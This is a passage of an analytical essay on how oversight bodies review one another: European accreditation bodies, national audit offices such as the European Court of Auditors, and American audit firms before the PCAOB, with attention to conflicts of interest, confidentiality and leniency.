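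The people who run Global ACI come from the organisations it oversees. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026) lists EA's president as chair of Global ACI's accreditation committee. The chair of the EA council that votes on European evaluations is also vice-chair of the global committee on the recognition arrangement. Such overlaps are natural in an association of members, and the voting rules keep people out of decisions on their own region. But the overlaps also mean that the chain of oversight, which runs from the laboratory up to the accreditation body, the region and the global association, leads back to the accreditation bodies.

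Global ACI is still settling its constitution. In May 2026 its chair, Brahim Houla, urged EA's members to accept a revised text, which provides that national law takes precedence over Global ACI's requirements and that the organisation must not compete in the market. The clause on national law leaves each member answerable to the courts and ministries of its own state, even though no outside body evaluates the group as a whole.

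Global ACI's members elect its leaders and can vote them out, but this does not show that it needs no other evaluator. Although elections protect the members against bad leadership, they do not protect the buyer of a car seat if the members and their leaders agree on a standard of checking that is too low.

### What evaluators stand to gain and lose

Every accreditation body must supply its fair share of evaluators. These evaluators know the work, can recognise an evasive answer, and take useful ideas back to their own organisations. But their employers will be evaluated too, so they may hesitate to write a severe report.

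The path to promotion adds to the pressure. An evaluator needs at least four evaluations to rise from trainee to team leader: one as a trainee, two as a team member and one as deputy leader. At each step, she needs positive feedback from her team leaders and the bodies she evaluated, and the committee must approve. Asking the evaluated body makes sense because it can tell whether she arrived unprepared or misunderstood the standard, but it may also resent her for correct findings. A region under evaluation rates its evaluators after seeing their findings and their response to its corrections.

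IAF and ILAC have limited the damage in two ways. The committee must look into the reasons for bad feedback, so it does not automatically end an evaluator's career. The criteria for evaluators also include standing by a conclusion based on evidence "despite pressure to change". But a committee cannot easily detect findings that an ambitious evaluator softened or left out, because nobody complains about them.

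The evaluated body also influences what the evaluators see. It lists the live assessments they could witness, following the team leader's criteria, and can assign its best assessors to those assessments. The evaluators choose from the list according to risk and should avoid seeing the same assessors at the same laboratory twice in a row. File review is harder to stage because the evaluators choose the files and the work is already done.

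Several rules work against favouritism:

- Nobody may evaluate a body that has employed her, or that she has advised as a consultant, within the past three years.
- The same person should not lead two successive full evaluations of the same body.
- Most members of a re-evaluation team must be new to the body.

These rules prevent an evaluator from judging her recent colleagues and make it hard for a cosy relationship to last, but they do not prevent reciprocity between employers. A2 does not explicitly ban sending an evaluator to a body whose staff recently evaluated her employer. It imposes only a general duty to be impartial and free of conflicting interests. Large teams with members from several countries make a direct exchange of favours difficult to arrange, since one friendly evaluator would have to persuade or outmanoeuvre the others. The danger is more diffuse, because all the evaluators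 know that a harsh reading of the rules could one day apply to them.

In specialised fields, the same people are likely to keep meeting. At the end of 2025, EA had 182 evaluators, including trainees, but only about 15 for validation and verification, which includes checking companies' reports of their greenhouse gas emissions. That field had 27 signatories, so there was roughly one qualified evaluator for every two bodies. The number of team leaders across all fields had fallen from 24 to 20 in a year, mainly through retirement. EA lets evaluators continue working for up to five years after they retire. This may help maintain numbers and also make evaluations franker, since a retired evaluator has less reason to worry about the next evaluation of her former employer.

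Training evaluators together can worsen their shared blind spots as well as reduce them. EA brings its evaluators together regularly so that they interpret the standards in the same way, and an accreditation body in Malta can reasonably expect the same treatment as one in Norway. But the better this works, the less likely an evaluator is to notice something her colleagues overlook. For laboratories, proficiency tests give some protection, because they can reveal a wrong measurement even when every assessor approved the method.

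### Reports that stay in the circle

A public list shows the signatories, their fields and any suspensions, but the evaluation reports are not public. The committee may agree to release a body's full report to particular interested parties at the body's request, but the recipients must keep it confidential. Similar restrictions apply to reports on regional groups, which also omit the names of the accreditation bodies and evaluators whom the visitors observed.

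Confidentiality may make an accreditation body franker about its weaknesses, because competitors of the laboratories it accredits will not read about them in the newspaper. It also lets evaluators write more bluntly. But only the body evaluated can start the process of releasing its report, so bodies with the worst reports can keep them private, and a reader who does receive a report cannot quote it publicly.

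The secrecy also makes shared reputation less effective at disciplining members. If buyers could compare reports, a body with a poor one might lose business even if its peers had approved it. For now, a body that passed comfortably looks the same on the list as one that passed after months of argument. Buyers learn of a serious problem only when the group suspends or expels the member, or when something goes wrong elsewhere.

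### One suspension in five years

EA publishes totals for its evaluations every year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations carried out | 25 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 85 |
| Reports the council discussed | 13 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 69 |
| Person-days of evaluation | 1,764 | 1,070 | 940 | 1,241 | 1,123 | 6,138 |
| Extraordinary evaluations | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
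| Suspensions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only suspension was of Ukraine's accreditation body, NAAU, in March 2021. By October 2024, NAAU was a signatory in eight of the arrangement's ten fields.

Belarus's accreditation body lost its EA membership, but not because of a peer evaluation finding. Counting it as a second failed evaluation would overstate how strict the peer evaluators were.

Suspensions are few, but evaluators do find problems. In 2025 they reported 106 non-conformities, or about six per evaluation, and made 128 comments on practices that met the requirements but could be better. The average evaluation over the five years took 72 person-days, which suggests more than a cursory review.

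In 2025 the council discussed 13 reports, and all 13 bodies remained signatories. One legitimate explanation is that a body has months to correct its faults before anyone votes, so a weak body that improves quickly never appears in the suspension figures. IAF and ILAC advise that a vote to make an applicant start again should be rare, because a report normally goes forward only once the evaluators and the committee agree that the applicant meets all the requirements. The pass rate at the vote is therefore bound to be high.

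EA also uses measures short of suspension. A regulator that can apply pressure in small steps will need its heaviest penalty less often. EA's 2025 programme included an extraordinary evaluation of Italy's accreditation body, a follow-up visit to Croatia's and two progress reports on inspection from Iceland's. In 2026 it carried out an extraordinary evaluation in Montenegro.

Lenient evaluation would produce the same figures. Suspending a body can harm every laboratory and exporter that depends on its accreditations, and the members who vote on the suspension go through the same process themselves. Evaluators might classify a serious fault as minor, or accept a promise of improvement in place of evidence. Outsiders could not tell, because the reports are confidential and the annual total counts an assessor's failure to notice a dangerous laboratory the same as a missing signature.

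A council that catches every failing body can issue as few suspensions as one that misses most of them. Suppose that the body deserves suspension in 1.2% of evaluations and that the council always suspends it. We would expect about one suspension in 85 evaluations. We would also expect about one if 10% deserved suspension but the council acted in only 12% of those cases (85 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.02), and it would then let seven or eight failing bodies through.

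More detailed figures could distinguish between the two explanations. If the same faults kept returning at the same body, evaluators would seem to have accepted weak corrections. EA could also have two teams evaluate the same body independently, then compare their findings. Since 2025 it has asked every team to examine three topics over a four-year cycle: accreditation across borders, the vetting of certification schemes and the use of accreditation symbols. This will help EA compare its members on those topics, but it was not designed to measure how many faults the teams miss.

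### Grenfell Tower and the limits of the record

Failures discovered by other means are a harder test. In June 2017, fire spread through the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, had issued a certificate for the cladding panels. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, had accredited the Board.

The public inquiry into the fire, which reported in 2024, condemned the manufacturer's conduct and found the certifier's work badly deficient. It also concluded that UKAS had not assessed rigorously enough, had not always made sure that organisations dealt with the failings it found, and had relied too much on the candour of those it assessed.

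Peer evaluators should catch faults like these. They read an accreditation body's files, watch its assessors and check how it follows up its findings. UKAS was a signatory to EA's agreement, so evaluators from other countries had visited it. EA does not publish their reports, so readers of the inquiry's findings cannot check whether the evaluators warned UKAS about the same weaknesses or missed them. In 2025 EA's council kept UKAS as a signatory in all ten fields, which may reflect improvements since the fire.

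One disaster is not enough to show how often peer evaluation fails, and UKAS was two steps removed from the panels. But the case illustrates what an outside check can do. The judge had no accreditation business and would never need a favourable vote from UKAS. Because he had the power to demand documents and question witnesses in public, he could describe the accreditation body's weaknesses to everyone, including people who had lost relatives.

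Independent research on how many faults these evaluations miss is scarce. The *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025), from European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), cites a 2022 European Commission report that found the legal framework for accreditation solid and effective. A Commission evaluation from the same year judged the framework efficient in balancing costs and benefits. The Commission is not one of the accreditation bodies, but it has close ties to EA, since it gave EA its official role and helps to fund it. A framework can also be efficient on paper while evaluators overlook faults, so these findings do not show how well the evaluators work.

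### The law behind the European circle

In most of the world, an accreditation body joins the arrangement because its customers want recognition abroad. Within the EU, Regulation 765/2008 requires it to undergo peer evaluation. The regulation, which has applied since January 2010, was part of a 2008 package that also laid down a common framework for EU product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026).

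Under the regulation, each member state relies on a single national accreditation body, which may not compete with those of other countries. The body must submit to peer evaluation, and the Commission has recognised EA as the organisation that runs it. If the body passes, public authorities across the European Economic Area must treat its accreditations as equivalent to those of their own country's body and accept test reports and certificates from the organisations it has accredited.

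Europe's legal guarantee of acceptance makes membership more valuable and strengthens the incentive to stay strict. A body that lost its status would lose that guarantee as well as some goodwill, so its managers have every reason to take an evaluation seriously. But its colleagues will also hesitate to vote for suspension, because it would do more harm to the body's laboratories and their customers.

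The law also requires member states to monitor their own accreditation bodies, so each body is overseen by its government as well as its peers. The Commission has an observer on the EA council that decides on evaluations, and so does EA's advisory board. EA encourages each body under evaluation to invite its national authorities to observe. Observers have no vote, but members may find it harder to approve a colleague without proper scrutiny when a Commission official is present.

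The obligation to accept certificates weakens one outside check on accreditation bodies. Previously, an authority that distrusted another country's accreditation body could demand new tests. Now, if that body has passed peer evaluation, the authority is legally required to accept the certificate unless another rule gives it grounds to act. Private buyers may still insist on more evidence.

That judgement can affect how much importers pay for carbon emissions. Since January 2026, the EU has put a carbon price on imports of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser, to match what its own producers pay. An independent verifier must check the emissions from making these goods, and a national accreditation body must accredit the verifier. If a careless body accredits a careless verifier, an importer may pay too little and a cleaner competitor may lose business. This work falls under validation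 and verification, the field where EA has the fewest evaluators per signatory.

The Commission has been preparing to revise the regulation. According to the European Parliament (2026), it planned to propose a new framework for product rules in the third quarter of 2026, along with new laws on standards and on market surveillance, in which authorities check products already on sale. Together these would form a European Product Act. EA's position on the plan is that the existing system of peer evaluation is robust.

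The proposals have moved at different speeds. The Commission had published its plan for standards by 7 October 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that it would go to Parliament and the member states. Two days earlier, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, still described the reform of the wider product framework as upcoming. A separate, narrower amendment to Regulation 765/2008 was already under way. The title of Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) indicates that this amendment concerns digital documents and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself.

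The TÜV-Verband wants the wider reform to create an EU Product Compliance Agency. It argues that member states share most product rules but still differ considerably in how they apply, supervise and enforce them. Its proposal builds on the Commission's idea of a European agency for market surveillance. Such an agency could provide a check on accreditation bodies that does not depend on their opinions of one another. For example, if inspectors bought a certified car seat from a shop and it broke in a crash test, they could trace the certificate back to the laboratory and the body that accredited it.

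## National audit offices that review one another

In the EU, an accreditation body answers to its government as well as to its peers, but a national audit office cannot safely do the same because it audits the government. Its auditors may have to report that the finance ministry's accounts are wrong or that the defence ministry paid too much for a ship. If either ministry supervised the office, it could delay the report, cut the office's budget or replace its head.

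Other public auditors are best able to judge how well a national audit office audits ministries, and since most countries have only one such office, the reviewers have to come from abroad. Other supervisors can do only part of the job. Parliament receives the office's reports and has the best claim to supervise it, but the governing party often controls parliament. A court can decide whether the office exceeded its powers, but not whether its auditors overlooked waste. A private firm can audit the office's own accounts, but accurate accounts don't show that the office audits ministries well.

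### Review by invitation

INTOSAI, the world organisation of national audit offices, adopted its first guidance on peer reviews in 2010. The current version, *Peer Review Guidelines* (GUID 1900, 2019), treats a review as advice between colleagues. Under these guidelines, an office decides for itself whether to undergo a review and need not accept any of the conclusions.

An office that wants a review first decides what it hopes to gain. It may want to know whether it follows international auditing standards, collect ideas for better methods, or raise its credibility through an outside endorsement. It then looks for reviewers, sometimes two years ahead. INTOSAI suggests approaching other offices informally, so that the office can easily ask someone else if they decline. The office should consider potential reviewers' experience, languages and any conflicts of interest, such as having been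 its donor or consultant.

The two sides then sign a memorandum of understanding. It sets out the questions, standards, timetable and costs, any limits on what the reviewers may see, and whether the report will be public. The needs and wishes of the office under review determine the scope. Reviewers do not normally assess the quality of individual audits. They might confirm that the office's manual requires solid evidence for every finding, but not check whether the finding about the ship was right.

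The fieldwork is lighter than an audit. The visitors read documents, interview people inside and outside the office, and may sample audit files. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the visitors need not back up what they hear with detailed tests, and INTOSAI warns them not to treat the review as an audit. The visitors invite the office to comment on a draft report. INTOSAI considers it good practice to publish the final report but leaves that decision to the office. The office also chooses which recommendations to follow and whether to ask the team back a few years later to see what has changed.

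The differences from accreditation are large.

| | Accreditation bodies in the EU | National audit offices |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the review | The law requires it | The office asks for it |
| Timing | At least every four years | When the office chooses |
| Choice of reviewers | A committee of members | The office |
| Scope | Every field in the arrangement | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Readers of the report | Mostly other members | Anyone, if the office publishes it |
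| Worst outcome | Suspension or expulsion | Criticism |

INTOSAI bases the voluntary principle on its own declaration about the independence of audit offices. Voluntary review protects that independence, because a government that could order a review might do so after an embarrassing audit and pick reviewers who would discredit the office. But it also allows the office that most needs criticism to avoid being reviewed.

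A few audit offices, including those of the United States and Indonesia, have a legal or other obligation to undergo peer review, according to INTOSAI. American government auditing standards call for an outside review at least every three years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, writes those standards. In 2005 a team led by Canada's audit office examined GAO's performance audits, which assess whether public programmes work well and give value for money, and gave a favourable opinion. A fixed interval stops an office from putting off a review in a difficult year, but it does not determine who the reviewers will be.

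### Four reviews of one auditor

The European Court of Auditors audits the EU's finances, as a national audit office audits a country's. Despite its name, it tries no cases. It has 27 members, one from each EU country, and about 970 staff. Four teams have reviewed it at its own invitation since 2007.

| Report | Lead reviewer | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Canada | Austria, Norway, Portugal |
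| January 2014 | Germany | France, Sweden |
| March 2020 | Estonia | Denmark, the Netherlands, the United States |
| June 2025 | Switzerland | Sweden, Canada, Slovenia |

The Canadian-led team reviewed how the European Court of Auditors planned, carried out and reported on its audits, and how it supported its auditors. The team compared the Court's manuals with international standards, examined working papers from a sample of audits, and questioned staff, members and outside readers. Its report, which the Court published, was favourable overall. The team found that the Court's system, as designed, met the standards, that each audit in the sample had enough evidence to support it, and that the Court worked independently and objectively.

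However, the reviewers found that the Court's quality assurance function, which was meant to check finished audits independently, was "not working as intended". The function had completed only one of its two reviews planned for 2007. The audit groups worked in separate "silos" and interpreted the rules differently. The Court was supposed to check whether anyone had acted on each performance audit two or three years after publication, but over the previous two years it had done so for only 4 of 20.

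Little of this can have surprised the Court, which had assessed itself in 2006 and drawn up action plans. The reviewers noted that many of its priorities matched the weaknesses they found. The review helped partly by confirming these weaknesses, quantifying some of them and putting them in a document that outsiders could read.

### What became of the criticisms

The German-led team was to examine the European Court of Auditors' performance audits and check what the Court had done about the recommendations of 2008. The Court's *Rapport sur l'examen par les pairs* (2013), which the team's leader signed in January 2014, lets readers trace several criticisms from one review to the next.

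| Criticism in 2008 | Situation at the next review |
|---|---|
| Audits took 29 months on average, against a limit of 18 | The average was 21.1 months in 2012, against the same limit |
| Members and staff did not renew their declarations of independence every year | The Court had introduced yearly declarations |
| The Court had no policy on compulsory rotation of staff | It had adopted rules in 2010 |
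| Quality assurance was not working as intended | The Court had largely followed the advice, but did not learn systematically from outside experts' opinions of its reports |
| The Court had followed up only 4 of 20 reports | It followed up a sample regularly and published the results, and the reviewers suggested covering every recommendation |

The Court carried out most fully the recommendations it could meet by adopting a rule, such as a yearly declaration, which requires a form and a deadline. It made real but incomplete progress on speeding up audits, which requires many people to work differently.

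Both teams counted the months from approval of the audit plan to publication of the report. The nine reports in the 2008 sample had taken between 18 and 39 months. The average for all such audits was about 25 months in 2010 and 21.1 in 2012. The Court had therefore cut the overrun from about eleven months in the 2008 sample to three in 2012, though the sample was small, so the true improvement may be larger or smaller. Every audit chamber was still missing its own deadlines.

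The official count also left out the preliminary study before each plan, which took another four months on average. Members of the European Parliament complained to the reviewers that some reports had arrived after their debates on the subject were over. Other readers called the recommendations predictable or even out of date.

The president of the European Court of Auditors wrote in the foreword to its activity report for 2014 that the Court had shortened its average audit time again that year. It had also set up a reform project to carry out recommendations from the peers, the Parliament and the Court's own working groups. The Court had set up a working group on slow audits early in 2013, while the German-led team was still collecting evidence. With three sources of pressure, it is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the peers.

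### Too close to the auditee

The German-led team's most serious criticism was new and concerned the Court's policy of "no surprises" towards the European Commission, the EU's executive and the main body the Court audits. Under this policy, auditors told the Commission about their questions, criteria and findings at every stage. The reviewers thought this openness was a sound basis for fair audits, but worried about its effects. Commission officials told the reviewers that they used the earliest contacts to try to influence the audit, especially the choice of countries to visit. Later, the two sides tended to settle disputes before the formal meeting about the draft, and both often went to great lengths to avoid disagreeing over the wording.

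The reviewers warned that the search for consensus could damage the Court's independence in practice, though not in law. They advised the Court to correct any mistakes the Commission pointed out, but to stop treating mutual satisfaction as a goal and to decide alone what to write in its reports.

Five years earlier, the Canadian-led team had found the Court independent and objective, and mentioned the long process of checking drafts mainly as a cause of delay. The Court may have grown closer to the Commission since then, or the second team, which concentrated on performance audits and studied eight in depth, may have seen more of the negotiations. Either way, a reader who relied on the first review would have been too confident, which is a good argument for changing the reviewers.

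The episode also shows the advantage of expert reviewers. Readers of a finished audit report see only the agreed wording, but the German-led team drew explicitly on its members' experience as auditors when it judged that the Court might be going too far.

They found the same closeness in smaller matters. The Court tracked the Commission's follow-up on its recommendations through the Commission's own database, which had no way to record a recommendation as partly carried out. When the Court sent Commission officials questionnaires about the quality of its audits, the auditors themselves chose the recipients.

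The Court had also decided to change one of its measures of success. It had been reporting the share of all its recommendations that audited bodies carried out, and now wanted to report the share of accepted recommendations that they carried out. If the Commission accepted 60 of 100 recommendations and carried out 54 of those 60, the old measure would give 54% and the new one 90%. The reviewers advised the Court to keep the old measure as well.

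### A narrower question

For the third review, the European Court of Auditors asked how well it was carrying out its strategy for 2018–2020. The agreed scope, given in the Court's *International Peer Review* (2020), left out the quality and relevance of the Court's audits and its wider governance.

Within those limits, the Estonian-led team was frank. After talking to more than 100 people, it reported that the Court's members disagreed about what its mission should be, that support for some goals varied across the organisation, and that the action plan had no yearly indicators of progress. One of the Court's directors told the team that the Court focused on what it wanted to do rather than what it wanted to achieve.

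The Court had also increased its output quickly, and the team warned that this could endanger quality. But the agreement gave the team no mandate to check whether quality had suffered, or what had happened to the advice of 2014, including the warning about independence. An office that can exclude awkward subjects from a review can avoid them without choosing timid reviewers.

The latest review of the European Court of Auditors began in autumn 2023. The Swiss-led team presented its preliminary findings to the Court's members and directors in October 2024 and submitted a first draft at the end of January 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Peer review of the European Court of Auditors* (2025), the review confirmed the Court's high standards and led to 14 recommendations.

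Between these visits the European Court of Auditors now evaluates itself. A revised international standard requires audit offices to assess their quality management every year. In *Our activities in 2025* (2026), the Court concluded that its system provided reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. That may well be true, but the Court would test such a statement from the Commission before accepting it.

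### Returning the visit

INTOSAI advises against two audit offices taking turns reviewing each other, because people may think the arrangement affects the offices' objectivity. This advice is clearer than anything in the accreditation rules, but it is not binding.

The Court and the Swiss Federal Audit Office have reviewed each other once. In 2015 the Court examined the Swiss office's strategy, audit planning and quality control, at the Swiss office's request. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office (2025), the conclusions were positive, and the Court praised its high-quality work, committed staff and highly professional management. The Court also recommended several changes, such as more flexible planning and closer alignment with international standards, and the Swiss office accepted them. In 2023 the Swiss office began leading the review of the Court, which had a similarly favourable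 result.

This does not prove that they exchanged favours. Both offices may deserve their praise, the reviews were eight years apart, and auditors from three other countries took part in the second. Still, the Swiss auditors knew when they reviewed the Court that it had written favourably about them. Readers cannot tell whether this influenced their review, and following INTOSAI's advice would have avoided that doubt.

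Looser ties between audit offices are easy to find, and they can make reviewers reluctant to offend. Norwegian auditors helped to review the European Court of Auditors in 2008, then joined a Court-led review of Lithuania's audit office in 2014. Canada and Sweden have each reviewed the Court twice. The Court also works with national auditors regularly, since it usually coordinates its inspections in EU countries with them. In his preface to the 2014 report, the head of Germany's audit office thanked the Court for a chance to strengthen working relations further.

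### Peers against governments

The German-led team raised one issue that it admitted was outside its remit. Each EU country nominates a member of the Court of Auditors, but there was no procedure for checking that nominees knew about auditing and were independent, although the EU's Court of Justice had one for its judges. Foreign auditors could raise the problem more easily than the Court of Auditors, which could not fix it itself and might have found it awkward to complain about the governments that chose its members.

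INTOSAI has used peer review for this purpose more systematically. Between January and April 2016, Austrian auditors examined the independence of the audit offices of Albania, Bhutan, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Vanuatu. In all but one case, an auditor from another country in the region joined them, with the Bahamas, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Japan and Moldova each providing one. Austria's development agency paid for much of the project.

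The reviewers worked from eight principles, including unrestricted access to information, freedom to publish, enough money, and job security for the head of the office. They sent out questionnaires and interviewed the auditors, legislators, government officials, and outsiders such as the World Bank and foreign diplomats. INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report Peer Reviews on Independence* (2016) compares the results.

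All seven constitutions contained provisions on the audit office's independence, but the protection was often weak:

- In three countries, a simple majority in parliament was enough to dismiss the head of the office.
- In another, a commission of the executive appointed the head and could dismiss him or her for reasons that included incompetence.
- Two heads had no immunity from prosecution for acts they carried out as part of their duties.
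- One office had no officially appointed head from February 2003 to February 2007.
- One country had removed the head of its office twice, in 2011 and 2014.

The offices' resources varied just as much. The largest had 2,121 staff and the smallest 12. One received 0.38% of the state budget and another 0.01%, although the figures are not strictly comparable because some countries counted only central government spending.

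To help the weak offices with these problems, the peers suggested that INTOSAI draft model laws, that the United Nations keep pressing for proper legal protection, and that aid donors promote the principles of independence in their projects. A government that ignores its own auditors may pay more attention to an organisation that lends it money. Peer review here lets foreign auditors help an office resist the government it audits.

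Leniency is less of a danger in such a review, because the criticism falls mainly on a government that did not choose the reviewers. The reviewers are more likely to be too harsh, since audit offices everywhere benefit from the belief that they deserve more money and freedom. INTOSAI's secretariat is also based at the Austrian Court of Audit, whose staff took part in every review. A finance minister could fairly call this lobbying, but anyone can check much of the evidence, such as the text of a constitution or whether an office had a head in 2005.

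The comparison labels the offices A to G instead of naming them, which makes it less useful to campaigners and members of parliament in those countries. Some of the offices can still be identified. Office A, for example, belongs to a fifth branch of the state, responsible for "transparency and control by the citizens", and Ecuador is the only one of the seven countries with such a branch.

### Chosen reviewers and public criticism

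An office that picks its own reviewers, agrees the questions with them and decides whether to publish their report has many chances to secure a favourable one. American audit firms once picked their own reviewers too. The Court's record gives this objection some support. The 2008 and 2025 reviews were favourable overall. The 2014 and 2020 reports also began by crediting the Court with progress, and the reviewers agreed the facts with the Court before they were published. The German-led team phrased much of its advice as things the Court "could consider", in keeping with INTOSAI's request that recommendations be "persuasive rather than prescriptive".

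But readers who do not know how an office chose its reviewers, and so suspect leniency, should discount the praise and still take the criticism seriously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all audit offices have a serious fault, that a strict reviewer reports such a fault 90% of the time and a lenient one 30%, and that neither reports faults that do not exist. The chance that an office has a serious fault is then about 9% after a clean report from the strict reviewer (0.05 / 0.55), but about 41% after one from the lenient reviewer (0.35 / 0.85). If either reviewer does report a fault, the fault is certainly there. The warning about the Court's closeness to the Commission is more convincing because it came from colleagues whom the Court had invited.

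Defenders of the practice reply that published criticism hurts an audit office no matter who chose the reviewers, because parliaments and journalists read it. INTOSAI likewise notes that an office hoping for reassurance may not welcome bad news, especially if the report will be public. Because of the likely publicity, it also suggests that offices assess themselves and start correcting faults before the reviewers arrive, so publicity can do some good even before the report is written.

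The 2014 review received attention from the press and from the European Parliament's budgetary control committee, which examines the Court's work. In March of that year, Public Finance Focus' *European auditors urged to improve value-for-money examinations* (2014) reported that the Court had made progress but needed to improve the quality and timeliness of its performance audits. Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Pierre AUDY related to 2012/2064(INI)*, a public record of parliamentary business, contains a proposed amendment that cites the review as showing that the bodies under audit influenced the Court's findings too much. The peers had warned only of a risk of this. The Court's reform project then took up both the Parliament's and the peers' recommendations.

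One article in the trade press and one proposed amendment are modest evidence, but they show that criticism from invited colleagues can reach people who have no obligation to the Court. The Court might have changed without them. An accreditation body's evaluators face stricter rules and can recommend harsher penalties, but people with no obligation to that body rarely read their confidential reports. The Parliament also has some power over the Court, because it decides every year whether to approve how the Court spent its own budget.

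This protection depends on an office's circumstances. The Court works in view of an elected parliament and a press corps, and it publishes its reviews even when they embarrass it. The smallest of the seven offices in INTOSAI's comparison had ten auditors, a head whom the executive could dismiss, and no practice of publishing its audit results. If foreign colleagues wrote a severe report about that office, it could withhold the report, and its parliament might never learn of the visit.

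## American audit firms, whose mutual review was replaced by a public inspector

Accounting firms are private businesses, not regulators, but investors rely on them to check the accounts of listed companies. For about 25 years, the firms that audited American listed companies reviewed one another. Congress then placed a public inspector above them. Researchers can therefore compare the findings of peer reviewers with those of the inspector, sometimes at the same firm, which they cannot do for accreditation bodies or national audit offices.

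### How one firm reviewed another

American auditors offered peer review as an alternative to government inspection. After several accounting scandals in the 1970s, a congressional subcommittee called for a public body to inspect audit firms. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme of peer review. Too few firms joined, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies. Large firms wanted to make review compulsory, but small ones opposed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, threatened to start its own inspections. AICPA members still rejected compulsory review in a first vote, but accepted it in January 1988.

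Every three years, a firm with listed clients had to choose as its reviewer a team put together by the AICPA, a team from an association of accounting firms, or another firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. Other firms carried out 914 of them, associations 73 and AICPA teams 14, so most firms had chosen the specific firm that reviewed them.

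The AICPA forbade direct exchanges, so if firm A reviewed firm B, B could not review A. Hilary and Lennox found no breaches. But the rule did not rule out a ring of three, in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A.

The reviewers examined a firm's system of quality control, meaning how it trained staff, accepted clients, supervised audits and stayed independent of the companies it audited. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the auditors' records of what they had checked, but did not repeat the audits. They then gave the whole firm one of four opinions.

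| Opinion | Meaning | Firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | More than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards | 507 |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 |

In one adverse opinion, the reviewers wrote that five of the six audits they had examined were substandard.

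The AICPA published each firm's latest review opinion, the weaknesses found and the firm's reply, which is far more than accreditation bodies publish about one another. An AICPA committee read every report and could demand improvements. Between 1978 and mid-2001 it ordered 55 early repeat reviews and 137 times required a firm to hire an outside consultant, for example to check accounts before the firm signed them off. In December 2001, an AICPA panel voted to expel a firm that had not taken the remedial steps it agreed to after an adverse opinion.

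### The board that watched the reviewers

Outsiders also oversaw the firms' reviews of one another. A Public Oversight Board of five members, most of them from outside the profession, represented the public. Its staff checked every review at least to some extent. The SEC's staff looked at the Board's own files and a sample of the reviews. On paper, the chain of oversight ran from the firms through the Board and the SEC to Congress.

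However, the Board depended on dues from the firms it watched. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether firms were obeying the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. Two weeks after the Board agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000, the AICPA section to which the firms belonged refused to pay for the Board's special reviews. Melvin Laird, the Board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years".

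The SEC and the five largest firms, known as the Big Five, soon agreed on a more limited set of checks. By mid-January 2002, the firms had still not handed over documents that the Public Oversight Board needed and had requested six months earlier, according to the Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

The Board also had a weak position in the reviews themselves. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Board, not the firm under review, as their main client. The AICPA's peer review committee rejected the idea.

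### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Deloitte had also done Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*.

In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its conclusions to Andersen, Enron announced that it would restate its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Deloitte then extended its review to a sample of audits from the Houston office, which audited Enron and had not been in the original selection. It also checked Andersen's guidance and training on the kinds of transaction that Enron had misreported. These included dealings with special purpose entities, separate legal bodies that a company can use to keep debts off its balance sheet.

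But Deloitte did not examine Andersen's audits of Enron. The programme's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and Andersen was already facing one.

Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified opinion, and Andersen announced it at the start of January 2002. The review had covered 240 audits, and Andersen called it the most extensive in its history. The result fell short of the programme's top grade because Deloitte added a letter of criticisms, though newspapers described it as a clean bill of health. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticised the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor.

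The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours watching Deloitte's review of Andersen. They visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, read its working papers and attended many of its meetings with Andersen. They agreed with Deloitte's opinion.

The Board correctly pointed out that an unmodified opinion gives no assurance about any particular audit. A firm with a sound system may still do one very bad audit. But Andersen also audited WorldCom, the telecommunications company whose accounting fraud came to light a few months later, so Enron is harder to dismiss as an isolated lapse.

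The rule about lawsuits was a serious flaw in the profession's standards. Investors sue auditors when they suspect a bad audit, so the rule kept reviewers away from some of the files most likely to contain serious faults. The AICPA had a separate committee for audits under litigation, but it relied largely on public documents and on colleagues of the auditors concerned. It did not interview the auditors and only occasionally looked at their working papers. The Board's 700 hours could not make up for this, because its staff were watching reviewers who followed the rule.

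The Board voted to dissolve itself on 20 January 2002 in protest against a new system of oversight that the SEC had discussed with the profession but not with the Board.

### Inspectors whom the firms did not choose

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later in 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them and investigates violations. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others every three years. Its first inspections began in May 2004.

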